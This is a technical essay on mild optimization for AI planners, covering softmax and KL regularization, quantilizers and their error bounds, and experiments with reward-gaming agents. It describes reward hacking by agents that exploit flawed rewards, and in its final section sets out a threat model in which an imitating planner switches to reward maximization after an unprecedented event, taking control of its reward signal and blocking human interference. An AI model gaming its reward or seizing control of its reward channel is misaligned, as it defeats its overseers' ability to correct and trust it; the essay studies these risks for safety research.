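A more formal argument for softmax comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers often regularize the policy by adding a second term to the objective. Entropy regularization rewards the system for spreading its choices over many actions. KL regularization penalizes it for moving away from a base policy, and developers use this kind of penalty when training language models on human ratings.

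For a single choice among plans, the KL version maximizes

(average score under p) − T × KL(p, b),

where KL(p, b) is the KL divergence of p from b, here with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. The distribution that maximizes this is softmax. To see why, one can rewrite the expression as T ln Z − T × KL(p, softmax), which is largest when p is softmax and the second term vanishes. Softmax is therefore a maximizer too, but it maximizes over ways of randomizing instead of over individual plans.

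The same penalty has another interpretation, as the damage a limited adversary could do. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe a game in which the planner chooses p, and an adversary who sees p then subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the score of each plan x. The adversary may also raise scores, by making Δ(x) negative, but the alterations have to satisfy

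Σ b(x) exp(Δ(x)/T) ≤ 1.

Under this limit, the adversary can lower the planner's average score by at most T × KL(p, b). The average of Δ(x)/T under p, minus KL(p, b), equals the average under p of ln[b(x) exp(Δ(x)/T)/p(x)]. This is at most 0, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which here is at most ln 1. The adversary does the most damage by setting Δ(x) to T ln(p(x)/b(x)), which lowers the scores of plans that the planner favours more than the base distribution does and raises the others. Since softmax maximizes the average score minus T × KL(p, b), it has the best worst-case average score of any rule.

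Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate such a game with two actions worth 2 and 1. If the base distribution gives the actions equal probability and the temperature is 1, softmax picks the better one 73 percent of the time. The adversary's best response is to lower the better action's value by 0.38 and raise the other's by 0.62. Both are then worth 1.62, so the planner gains nothing by changing its odds. If the planner used argmax, the adversary could concentrate on the better action and cut its value to almost 1.31.

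Eysenbach and Levine's own theorem uses entropy instead of KL divergence and applies to whole sequences of actions. If rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the regularized objective equals the worst average reward over a set of altered rewards, which they describe as those not too much smaller than the original.

Brekelmans and colleagues point out that leaving out the base distribution has an odd consequence. In the two-action example, the worst alteration would raise both rewards to 2.31, so the theorem would protect the planner only against increases. It would also suggest that stronger regularization can make a policy less robust. Neither problem arises when the adversary's limit includes the base distribution. The planner behaves the same either way, because entropy and KL regularization lead to the same policy when the base distribution is uniform.

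Eysenbach and Levine also tested entropy-regularized learners on simulated robots. In one task, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary learner had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the regularized one had learned many and often got around it. In another task, the robots had to insert a peg into a hole that the experimenters moved in whatever direction caused the most trouble. Both learners coped with small shifts, only the regularized one coped with shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that.

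The regularized learners did more than add noise. In a navigation task, the regularized policy was nearly deterministic while it passed costly areas and became more random afterwards. Like regularization, adding random noise to an ordinary policy helped it avoid a new obstacle, but the noise also sent it into the costly areas.

Most of these tests changed the robot's surroundings rather than its reward. Eysenbach and Levine also altered the reward on four simulated control tasks, and the regularized learner's worst-case result was much better than the ordinary learner's. But they took the alterations from the set their theorem covers, so the result does not show whether real scorers' errors fall within that set.

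### Errors outside the adversary's limits

In the KL version, no term in the adversary's sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can cut plan x's score by at most T ln(1/b(x)). For a plan with one chance in a million under the base distribution, that limit is 13.8 times the temperature, the same lead that gave the extreme plan even odds. Even to cut the score by 13 times the temperature, the adversary would have to raise the scores of all the other plans by an average of about 0.58 times the temperature. Protecting the boy against a mistake of ten million would require a temperature of more than 700,000.

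The set also leaves out any scorer that overrates some plans and underrates none, because no underrated plans offset the overrated ones. Small errors of this kind do little harm. For any pattern of errors Δ, the guaranteed average result falls by at most T ln Σ b(x) exp(Δ(x)/T) if that quantity is positive. If the scorer overrates a single one-in-a-million plan by 5 temperatures, this limit is about 0.00015 temperatures. If it overrates the plan by 20, the guarantee falls by about 6.2 temperatures, and each further temperature of error lowers it by almost one more.

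Errors in the predictive model are a separate problem, because a plan may lead to a different outcome than the model predicts. Eysenbach and Levine prove that regularization can protect against limited differences of this kind, but only if the system trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one its users care about. Calculating that reward requires knowing how unpredictable each action's results are, which can be difficult without a good model of the environment.

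One researcher has objected that almost any sensible form of regularization is optimal against some adversary, so a method should be judged by how closely its adversary resembles the errors one expects. A single penalty can also correspond to more than one adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues note that earlier work had matched the KL penalty with a smaller, differently shaped set of alterations.

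For planners, the most worrying errors are huge overestimates of plans that are very rare under the base distribution. The guarantee covers only slightly larger errors for rarer plans. Making a plan a thousand times rarer raises the largest error it covers by just 6.9 times the temperature.

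## Choosing at random among the top fraction of plans

Softmax fails when a scoring mistake is large enough, because it responds to how far one score leads the others. The q-quantilizer does not have this weakness because it uses only the order of the scores. A plan that leads by ten million ranks first, just as it would with a lead of one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the q-quantilizer in 2015 for planners whose scores leave out some of what people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces the formal version, includes her example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

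### The rule

A quantilizer needs a base distribution b, a proxy score for each plan and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the plans by score and goes down the ranking until the plans it has passed add up to probability q under b. It then draws one of those plans, keeping their relative odds under b. Each plan above the cut-off therefore gets probability

p(x) = b(x)/q,

each plan below it gets none, and a plan that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left.

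Suppose that 45 percent of human sellers hire a local agent, 40 percent put a sign in the yard, 14 percent hold an auction and 1 percent spread false rumours, and that the planner with a house to sell starts from this distribution. The auction has the highest expected price, followed by the rumours, the agent and the sign. If q is 20 percent, the top fraction consists of the auction's 14 percentage points, the rumours' 1 point and 5 of the agent's 45. The planner therefore holds an auction 70 percent of the time, hires the agent 25 percent of the time and spreads rumours 5 percent of the time. Its average expected price is about $16,900, compared with $14,800 for the human sellers. The satisficer that picked at random among its adequate plans spread rumours one time in three.

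At q = 1, a quantilizer samples from the base distribution, so it imitates people if that distribution describes what they do. As q approaches zero, it becomes argmax over the plans with nonzero base probability.

If the boy with the blackboard had a million ordinary plans, each as likely as the scribbling, a 1-percent quantilizer would choose scribbling about once in 10,000 times, however high it scored. The rest of the time it would pick from the best 1 percent of his ordinary plans, which softmax would not do at a temperature high enough to make scribbling rare.

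A planner cannot rank every possible plan, but it can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution and pick at random from the ten that score highest. A plan x appears in the sample 1,000 × b(x) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The plan's overall chance is therefore at most 100 × b(x), the same cap as for an exact 1-percent quantilizer. Always taking the single best plan in the sample would be best-of-n, a common method for language models. Small values of q take a lot of computation, since a one-in-a-million quantilizer has to score at least a million plans. According to GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page on the subject, the quantilizer is more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

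### The bound on hidden costs

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of plan x, meaning harm that the score leaves out. One way to define it is the amount by which the plan leaves people worse off than doing nothing, or zero if it does not. A quantilizer never gives a plan more than b(x)/q, so its expected hidden cost is

Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (b(x)/q) c(x) = (1/q) Σ b(x) c(x).

The sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. A 10-percent quantilizer therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times as large, and a 1-percent quantilizer at most 100 times as large. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why the scorer overrates them.

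The inequality is guaranteed only if costs are never negative. The derivation involves multiplying both sides of p(x) ≤ b(x)/q by c(x), and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the direction. Suppose half of the plans have a hidden cost of 100 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 100, which counts as a cost of −100. The average cost under the base distribution is zero, so the bound is also zero. But if the costly half scores higher, a 50-percent quantilizer picks only costly plans, and its average hidden cost is 100.

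Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher average score. The guarantee is that, for every nonnegative cost function, the rule's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single plan x and zero to all the others, so the rule's probability of choosing x, p(x), can be at most b(x)/q, where b(x) is the probability of x under the base distribution. Since x could be any plan, this cap applies to all of them. A rule maximizes its average score under the cap by giving the top-scoring plan as much probability as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. No other rule can do better, because moving probability from a lower-scoring plan to a higher-scoring one that is still below its cap never lowers the average score. This is why softmax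 had a lower average score than the top-1-percent draw in the earlier comparison, where both had the same cap.

### How the choice of q changes the result

Suppose 0.01 percent of the base plans are harmful, and each of these scores 1 but has a true value of -49. Suppose the ordinary plans have accurate scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Bits of selection | Chance of a harmful plan | Average score | Average true value |
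|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 1% | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 100% | 1.00 | −49 |

The chance of harm is exactly 1/q times the base rate in every row, so the bound cannot be tighter. Lowering q from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the average score by only 0.045 but adds 0.45 to the expected harm, and the planner is then no better than an imitator. At 0.01 percent, the top fraction contains only harmful plans, so choosing from it at random makes no difference.

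The average true value is about 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which is highest at q = 0.1. If each harmful plan reduced true value by 5,000 instead of 50, the best q would be 1, and the average true value would be zero. If the harm were any larger, the planner should do nothing.

Other selection methods can show the same rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns for best-of-n and similar methods. As selection gets stronger, the true reward may keep improving, keep declining, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve.

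No value of q helps if only harmful plans get high scores, because the scorer itself is then the problem. One proposed variant draws from all plans that score within some percentage of the best score, instead of from a fixed fraction of plans. This is less likely to let in mediocre plans, but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the blackboard example, only the scribbling would come within 10 percent of the best score.

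### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

A plan can turn out better or worse than its score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses how this changes the guarantees. He writes a plan's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden value, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden value averages at least −k over human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The reasoning is that a teacher who fails to mention a requirement should still usually meet it in her own behaviour. Carey then compares the worst-case performance of argmax, quantilization and imitation.

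Suppose the hidden value is never positive, so there are only hidden losses, which can be any size. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average score minus k/q, which is Taylor's bound in another form. For any other rule, some pattern of losses makes it do no better than a quantilizer with the same cap is guaranteed to do. Argmax can lose up to k divided by the base probability of its chosen plan, which is a million times k if there are a million equally likely plans. If plans vary continuously, so that no single plan has positive probability, the possible loss has no limit. Carey points out that the same is true of methods that add an imitation term to the score and then choose the plan with the highest total.

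Even small hidden gains weaken the bound. If the hidden value can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 10 percent, the quantilizer can lose at most 0.1 if there are no hidden gains. Allowing gains of up to 0.1 raises that maximum to 1.0, because small gains on many ordinary plans can offset a large loss on a few high-scoring ones in the average over all plans.

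If instead no plan can lose more than c but gains are unlimited, quantilization is never the best choice. A quantilizer with q below 1 leaves out at least part of the lower-ranked plans. In the worst case, those plans have enormous hidden gains, which keep the average over the demonstrations at −k, while every plan the quantilizer might pick loses the full c. Argmax also loses at most c and starts from a higher score, while imitation loses only k on average. Either may have the better guarantee, depending on the scores and on how k compares with c, but the quantilizer cannot beat both. This result is due to the unlimited gains. Losses were also limited in the example with harmful plans that lose 50, but there were no hidden gains and the 10-percent quantilizer did best.

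When losses and gains are both unlimited, only imitating the demonstrators carries any guarantee. Any other rule picks some plan more often than the demonstrators do and another plan less often. A huge loss on the first plan and an offsetting gain on the second would leave the demonstrators' average unchanged but make the rule's average far worse.

| Hidden value of a plan | Argmax | q-quantilizer | Imitation |
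|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | Top score minus k/b(x) for its chosen plan x | Average score of the top fraction minus k/q | Average score minus k |
| Losses up to c, unlimited gains | Top score minus c | Average score of the top fraction minus c | Average score minus k |
| Unlimited losses and gains | None | None | Average score minus k |

It is unclear which row describes a real task. Quantilizing makes most sense when a modest improvement on human performance is enough, when the scores and demonstrations together cover everything important, and when the planner will not make rare, unrecorded benefits rarer. Fairly common plans must also score well above the average, or quantilizing gains nothing over imitation. An open-ended task seems closer to the bottom row. Ordinary human actions may have very large long-term effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average. A capable planner could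 predict some of those effects, and its scores might favour the bad ones. As MIRI acknowledges, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be extremely good or extremely bad.

These difficulties arise because Carey's k is a net figure, so gains can offset losses. If k were instead the average size of the scorer's errors, regardless of direction, the k/q bound would hold again, because the size of an error is never negative. Designers would then need a way to measure that average.

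### Setting q from the scorer's measured error

*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from gaming their rewards over many steps, argues that a quantilizer's fraction and base distribution are difficult to choose well. But if the average error under the base distribution is at most k, the best fraction is simply the q that maximizes the average score of the top fraction minus k/q. In the worked example, k was 0.005, which gave 10 percent. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best q is √(2k), so reducing the scorer's error to a quarter halves the best q.

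The researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed a way to obtain such a bound from data. His planner learns from labelled examples to predict a probability distribution over how good each plan might be, rather than a single score. The designer holds back some of the examples and measures the planner's surprise on them, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to each true value. Surprise is low when the prediction was confident and correct. From the average surprise on the held-back examples, standard statistics gives an upper limit B, called a generalization bound, that very probably holds for new plans from the same base distribution.

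A rule that selects more narrowly may encounter more surprise, but if we add a constant C so that surprise is never negative, the proof of Taylor's bound applies again, and average surprise under a rule with cap 1/q is at most (B + C)/q. The planner considers every assignment of true values to plans that respects this limit and picks the distribution over plans with the highest worst-case average value. A smaller q raises the scores but loosens the limit, which allows more pessimistic possibilities. The planner's level of optimization therefore depends on how reliable its knowledge has proved to be, rather than being set by hand.

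Generalization bounds are often loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a digit-recognition program whose estimated error rate is 1.8 percent. In his own toy examples, he assumed a bound more than ten times the actual error. Using a loose bound need not make the chosen plans much worse. If the designer in the worked example overestimated k tenfold, as 0.05, the planner would set q at about 32 percent, and the average true value of its chosen plans would fall from 0.90 to 0.83.

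Rare disasters are harder to allow for. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, a test on 1,000 plans has a 90 percent chance of finding none. The measured error would then be zero, and a planner that relied on that figure would shrink q until it picked only harmful plans. Finding no harmful plans among 1,000 shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 percent are harmful. If the designer also knows that no plan can do more than 50 units of harm, k is at most 0.15 and q should be about 55 percent. Without a limit on how bad a plan can be, no number of clean tests can bound the average error. The labels also have to reflect true value, because the test cannot detect a plan that looks better than it is to the people who label it.

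When only the average size of the errors is known, the best rule is always a quantilizer. Under Gillen's bound on surprise, the best rule is often a quantilizer, but in some of his examples the best rule also drops the highest-scoring plans because the estimates of their value are too noisy.

### Cutting off the very top

If the highest-scoring plans are the ones that exploit the scorer, leaving them in the draw seems odd. A forum contributor asked in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* why a quantilizer should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the plan at the 99th.

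In the worked example, a random draw between the 90th and 99th percentiles would never pick a harmful plan, because all the harmful plans are in the top 0.01 percent. The average score would drop only from 0.95 to 0.945, and the average true value would rise from 0.90 to 0.945.

The worst-case guarantee, however, gets slightly weaker. The rule now spreads its choices over 9 percent of the base distribution instead of 10, so it can make a plan up to 11.1 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. An ordinary 9-percent quantilizer has the same cap and a higher average score, 0.955, so it is the better choice for someone who has no idea where the harmful plans are. Taking exactly the 99th-percentile plan is much worse by this measure, because if that plan is harmful, the planner picks it every time.

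The case for truncation depends on knowing something about where the errors are. According to one reply to the forum question, truncation is acceptable for simple jobs such as stacking blocks, if most of the danger comes from plans around the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile plan is good enough. It is less useful for curing cancer, which requires a plan well outside what people normally try. Another reply is about errors that follow a known heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large mistakes are rare but not exponentially rare. A planner that also knew how true values vary could calculate the best percentile and always take the plan there, without randomness. But small mistakes in those distributions can change the best percentile substantially.

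A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, explored such cases in 2023. In one of the toy models in its *AISC team report*, a plan's true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The scoring error is also normal, but its standard deviation varies from plan to plan and averages about 3.3. A high score then mostly indicates a noisy estimate. The expected true value is highest at a score only a little above zero and falls back towards the average as scores become extreme. Removing the top-scoring plans would help here, although a planner that knew the distributions could rescore its plans instead.

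Another model, which the team called Goodhart's rollercoaster, combines three sources of heavy-tailed error, each centred on a different value. The expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases, so some of the worst scores to select for are in the middle of the range. A planner that excluded only the highest-scoring plans would keep the plans with those middle scores.

Harmful plans can also survive truncation because there are too many of them. If 2 percent of the base plans fool the scorer and outscore everything else, they make up 20 percent of the choices of a 10-percent quantilizer. Discarding the top 1 percent removes only half of them, and the rest still make up 11 percent of the choices. Truncation also works poorly when the scorer has a maximum score that many good plans reach too, because the harmful plans then tie with the good ones and can't be discarded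 first by rank.

### Tests in small environments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe a false reward. One example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, such as every position on a grid. It then chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. Because the rule uses a threshold instead of a fixed fraction, it is the random-draw satisficer described earlier, applied to states instead of plans.

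They proved that this agent does well if false rewards are rare and good states are common. In their model, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that, for any reward level r, at most a fraction r of the states have true rewards below r. If m of the N states may be corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), and the average true reward is at least (1 − √(m/N))². This holds because at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold, at most m of those are corrupt, and the rest have true rewards of at least δ. With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, the agent loses no more than about 6 percent of the maximum reward.

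The result also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that uses softmax over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. An agent that randomizes over the two states reaches the good one half the time.

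The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The experiment compared three kinds of agent over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action, took the action with the highest estimated value, except one time in ten, when it moved at random. Softmax Q-learning chose actions by softmax at temperature 2. The quantilizing agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

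| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile and observed an average reward of about 0.92. Softmax also spent most of its time on that tile. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning and usually earned far more true reward. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.45, because in any one run it might settle on a goal tile or on the corrupt one.

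With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the averages of 0.60 and 0.72 expected from an agent that picks evenly among the goal tiles and one corrupt tile. With one goal tile, the expected average is 0.45, well above what the agent achieved at any threshold. All three thresholds let in the same tiles, so the drop from 0.378 to 0.049 cannot come from the degree of softening. Something in how the agents explored or learned must also have mattered. At the highest threshold, the quantilizing agent barely beat softmax. The grid also falls outside the theorem, which assumes that good states are common, whereas most of these tiles are worth only 0.1.

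Carey tested quantilizers that learn from human demonstrations. He ranked recorded games by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He tried several values of q, from one half down, and compared the results with imitation of all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward, which went with better performance in the human demonstrations. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely. There were 901 recorded games for Mountain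 Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car in Mountain Car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot in Hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the player in Video Pinball trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved a better true score than the reinforcement learners in each environment. In Hopper, the 1-percent quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

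This pattern doesn't match the theory, which gives quantilizers a useful guarantee only in Video Pinball, because only that game of the three has hidden losses and no hidden gains. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and learned an approximation of its top fraction. The sample may have been too small in places, since 1 percent of 380 games is about four games. The tests are good evidence that quantilizing can beat maximizing a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence that it improves on copying people, which it would have to do to justify the extra risk.

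Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, planned tests with larger neural networks, using a connection between quantilizers and softmax. Softmax over a base distribution becomes a quantilizer if every plan that reaches a threshold gets the same score and every plan below it gets a score of minus infinity. Replacing that sharp step with a smooth curve that levels off above the threshold would let existing reinforcement learning methods approximate a quantilizer. In the basic version of the tests, Kolb would cap the total reward in this way and compare the result with ordinary softmax-style training, in environments with deliberately flawed rewards.

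*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on robots, using a softened choice among a fixed number of candidates instead of a quantilizer. A model that turns images and instructions into robot movements proposed 75 candidate actions, and another component predicted how safe and useful each would be. As the number of candidates grew, taking the highest score increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic predictions. The experimenters tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, with a parameter β that runs from 0 for a uniform draw to infinity for argmax. Without selection, the model completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. Some settings of β improved on this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft choice, with β = 0.5, lost most of the gain.

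## The distribution the plans are drawn from

The 1/q bound limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to its base distribution. If one base plan in ten is disastrous, a 10-percent quantilizer could choose only disastrous plans without breaking the bound. Softmax and KL penalties have the same limitation, because they also measure departure from a base. MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution. Demski and Garrabrant point out that quantilization lets designers specify a safe class of actions without trusting each action in it, but designers still need a reason to believe that bad actions are rare in that class.

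### Three base distributions for one task

Suppose a robot has to make a cup of coffee. A plan is a sequence of 1,000 motor commands, with ten options for each command. The scorer checks a sensor meant to detect a full cup, but splashing boiling water over the counter also triggers it. The numbers here are invented.

The simplest base distribution makes every sequence of commands equally likely. Almost all of these plans leave the robot twitching on the floor. Among the rest, plans for the result that requires fewer specific commands are far more common, as in the earlier counting argument about satisficers. If making coffee requires 200 specific commands and the harmful result, splashing water, requires 150, harmful plans outnumber useful ones by 10⁵⁰ to one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a uniform base distribution when it applies its theorem to quantilizers.

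Alternatively, people could operate the robot with a joystick. Suppose they make coffee in half their attempts and splash water in one in 10,000. The top half of their plans then consists almost entirely of successes.

People are too slow to supply every plan, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate them and sample plans from it. Suppose the model succeeds 40 percent of the time. It was trained on only a limited number of recordings and gives some probability to movements no operator would make, so it splashes water once in 1,000 attempts.

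| Base distribution | Useful plans | Harmful plans | q at which nearly every draw fills the cup or fools the sensor | Chance of harm at that q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences equally likely | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵⁰ or less | Almost certain |
| Human operators | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | At most 1 in 5,000 |
| Model of human operators | 2 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | At most 1 in 400 |

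Once the top fraction q contains all the useful and harmful plans, increasing q adds only useless ones. The planner then picks useful and harmful plans less often, but in the same proportion. In a good base distribution, therefore, useful plans greatly outnumber harmful plans with equally high scores.

An imitator can also be much worse at a task than the people it imitates. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, gives the example of an AI that could solve Sudoku by its own methods but not in the way a person does. If it imitates a person filling in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong, even if the person would solve it nearly every time. A quantilizer that draws from those attempts is unlikely to solve it either. With 50 empty squares and a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, about one attempt in 200 would succeed. At 70 percent per square, about one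 in 55 million would.

If an imitator can predict almost exactly what a person will do, its distribution contains hardly any other plans, and a quantilizer has little to choose among. One suggestion is to use the range of plans that results from varying the person's circumstances, such as the order in which she sees her options or the words she has just been thinking of. Some variations would make her decisions worse, as changing the room temperature would if she were deciding whether to wear a jacket. Another suggestion is to stop imitating people and give more probability to actions that score well on some measure of low impact, but this approach depends on that measure being sound.

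### Tasks beyond human ability

A quantilizer needs to optimize only mildly to make coffee, because people already make it well enough. But people want advanced AI to do many tasks that they can't do themselves.

Suppose a person trying to cure cancer would propose a working plan once in a billion attempts, and a plan that lowers the cancer rate by giving people some other fatal illness once in 100 million. MIRI uses the second plan as an example of a perverse plan that a human base distribution should make less likely. Here it is unlikely, but still ten times as likely as a cure. With q at one in a billion, the upper bound on the chance of harm is ten, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed one.

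The chance of harm at that q is guaranteed to be at most 1 percent only if harmful plans make up less than one in 100 billion of the base distribution. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 billion sampled plans, none of them harmful, so nobody could establish by sampling that the planner is safe, even if it is.

Asking a language model for the work of an exceptional expert does not avoid the problem. A model that writes as a good, ordinary biologist is equally unlikely to cause a disaster or make a great discovery. If designers push it towards much rarer outputs, it may write as a biologist more capable than any who has lived, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be one, because such an AI could also produce an unusually clever plan.

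Some tasks need only a modest improvement on what people do. If the quality of human plans follows a normal distribution, a random plan from the top 1 percent is about 2.7 standard deviations better than average, and one from the top billionth is about 6.2 better. The first 6.6 bits of selection therefore add 2.7 standard deviations, while the next 23.3 bits add only another 3.5 and make the bound ten million times looser. A planner that always worked as well as a skilled person does on her best day in a hundred would be valuable in most offices and laboratories.

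This reply works for jobs where consistently good performance is enough, but not for jobs where even the best human attempts fail. Nobody has produced a convincing list of important problems that a slightly better-than-human planner would solve.

### An imitator with a few bits of steering

A quantilizer that draws from human plans is nearly equivalent to a human imitator steered by an optimizer that can send only a few bits. For q = 25 percent, the imitator proposes four plans and the optimizer sends two bits to pick one. Neither system makes any plan more than four times as likely as it was under the imitator.

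One forum post extends the equivalence to plans that are random computer programs. It argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs as well as a perfect optimizer limited to n bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. If the computer ignores whatever follows the end of a program, the best plan that n bits can describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ random draws, so the top 2⁻ⁿ of plans must be roughly as good. Conversely, the optimizer can pick from a numbered list of plans produced by a fixed random-number generator. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ plans long, at least one of them is almost certainly in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to give its number.

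The effect of a few bits of selection depends on the distribution they select from. The post is therefore too quick to call quantilizers a failure on the grounds that safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory. In the coffee example, four human plans include a harmful one at most 4 times in 10,000, so even a malicious optimizer using 2 bits to choose among them could do no more harm than the 1/q bound permits. With 30 bits, it could choose among about a billion human plans, which is much less safe. If all command sequences are equally likely, finding one that makes coffee takes about 664 bits, enough to specify 83 characters of computer code.

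The equivalence also leaves out the computation inside the machine. A powerful optimizer limited to a two-bit channel might find another way to influence the world, for example by disturbing the computer's memory. A quantilizer that samples a few plans and ranks them need not contain such an optimizer.

### Why a good imitator can be a bad base

Language model developers already rely on an imitative base, because their KL penalty keeps a model close to an earlier version that only predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail against a capable planner even when the imitator is ideal.

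Training measures error in a direction that barely penalizes an imitator for occasionally doing things the person never does. Suppose a person never throws a kettle, but her imitator throws it 1 percent of the time. Training tries to minimize the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which is only 0.0145 bits here. A planner that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something she never does. A 1-percent quantilizer, which samples from the top-ranked 1 percent of the imitator's behavior, could throw the kettle every time if throwing it ranked highest.

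More training would reduce that 1 percent in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues are concerned with unfamiliar ones. They consider a Bayesian imitator with a large set of hypotheses about how the person chooses her actions. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and its initial weight halves with every extra bit of program length. The imitator shifts weight towards the programs that have predicted the person best, then takes a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

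For any program that has predicted the person well so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then takes whatever actions maximize the reward. Both programs have made the same predictions about the person's past behaviour, so their relative weight depends only on the extra length. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator has to assign a probability of at least about one in a million to the person becoming a reward maximizer when the event happens. A planner with a KL budget of 20 bits can make that outcome certain. It uses the budget only for the switch, because the longer program predicts everything the planner does afterwards.

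The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration. In the theorem, the extra length consists of descriptions of the event and the score, a number related to the planner's target score, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Adding up rewards takes very little code. The number is harder to assess, though the planner can choose its target partly to keep the number simple.

The argument depends on maximization being simple to describe. Spelling out 1,000 arbitrary motor commands with ten options each would take about 3,300 bits, far more than an ordinary KL budget would allow. "Find the actions with the highest reward" specifies an equally long sequence in far fewer bits. A careful imitator therefore has more difficulty ruling out reward maximization than most other strange behaviours, and it may be among the most dangerous of them. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an AI that could secure maximal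 reward only by taking control of its reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

Extra training data helps very slowly, because it makes simple unprecedented events scarcer but does not eliminate them. The arrival of a round-numbered date, for example, is unprecedented and easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A planner could imitate people until a simple unprecedented event occurs and save most of its budget for afterwards.

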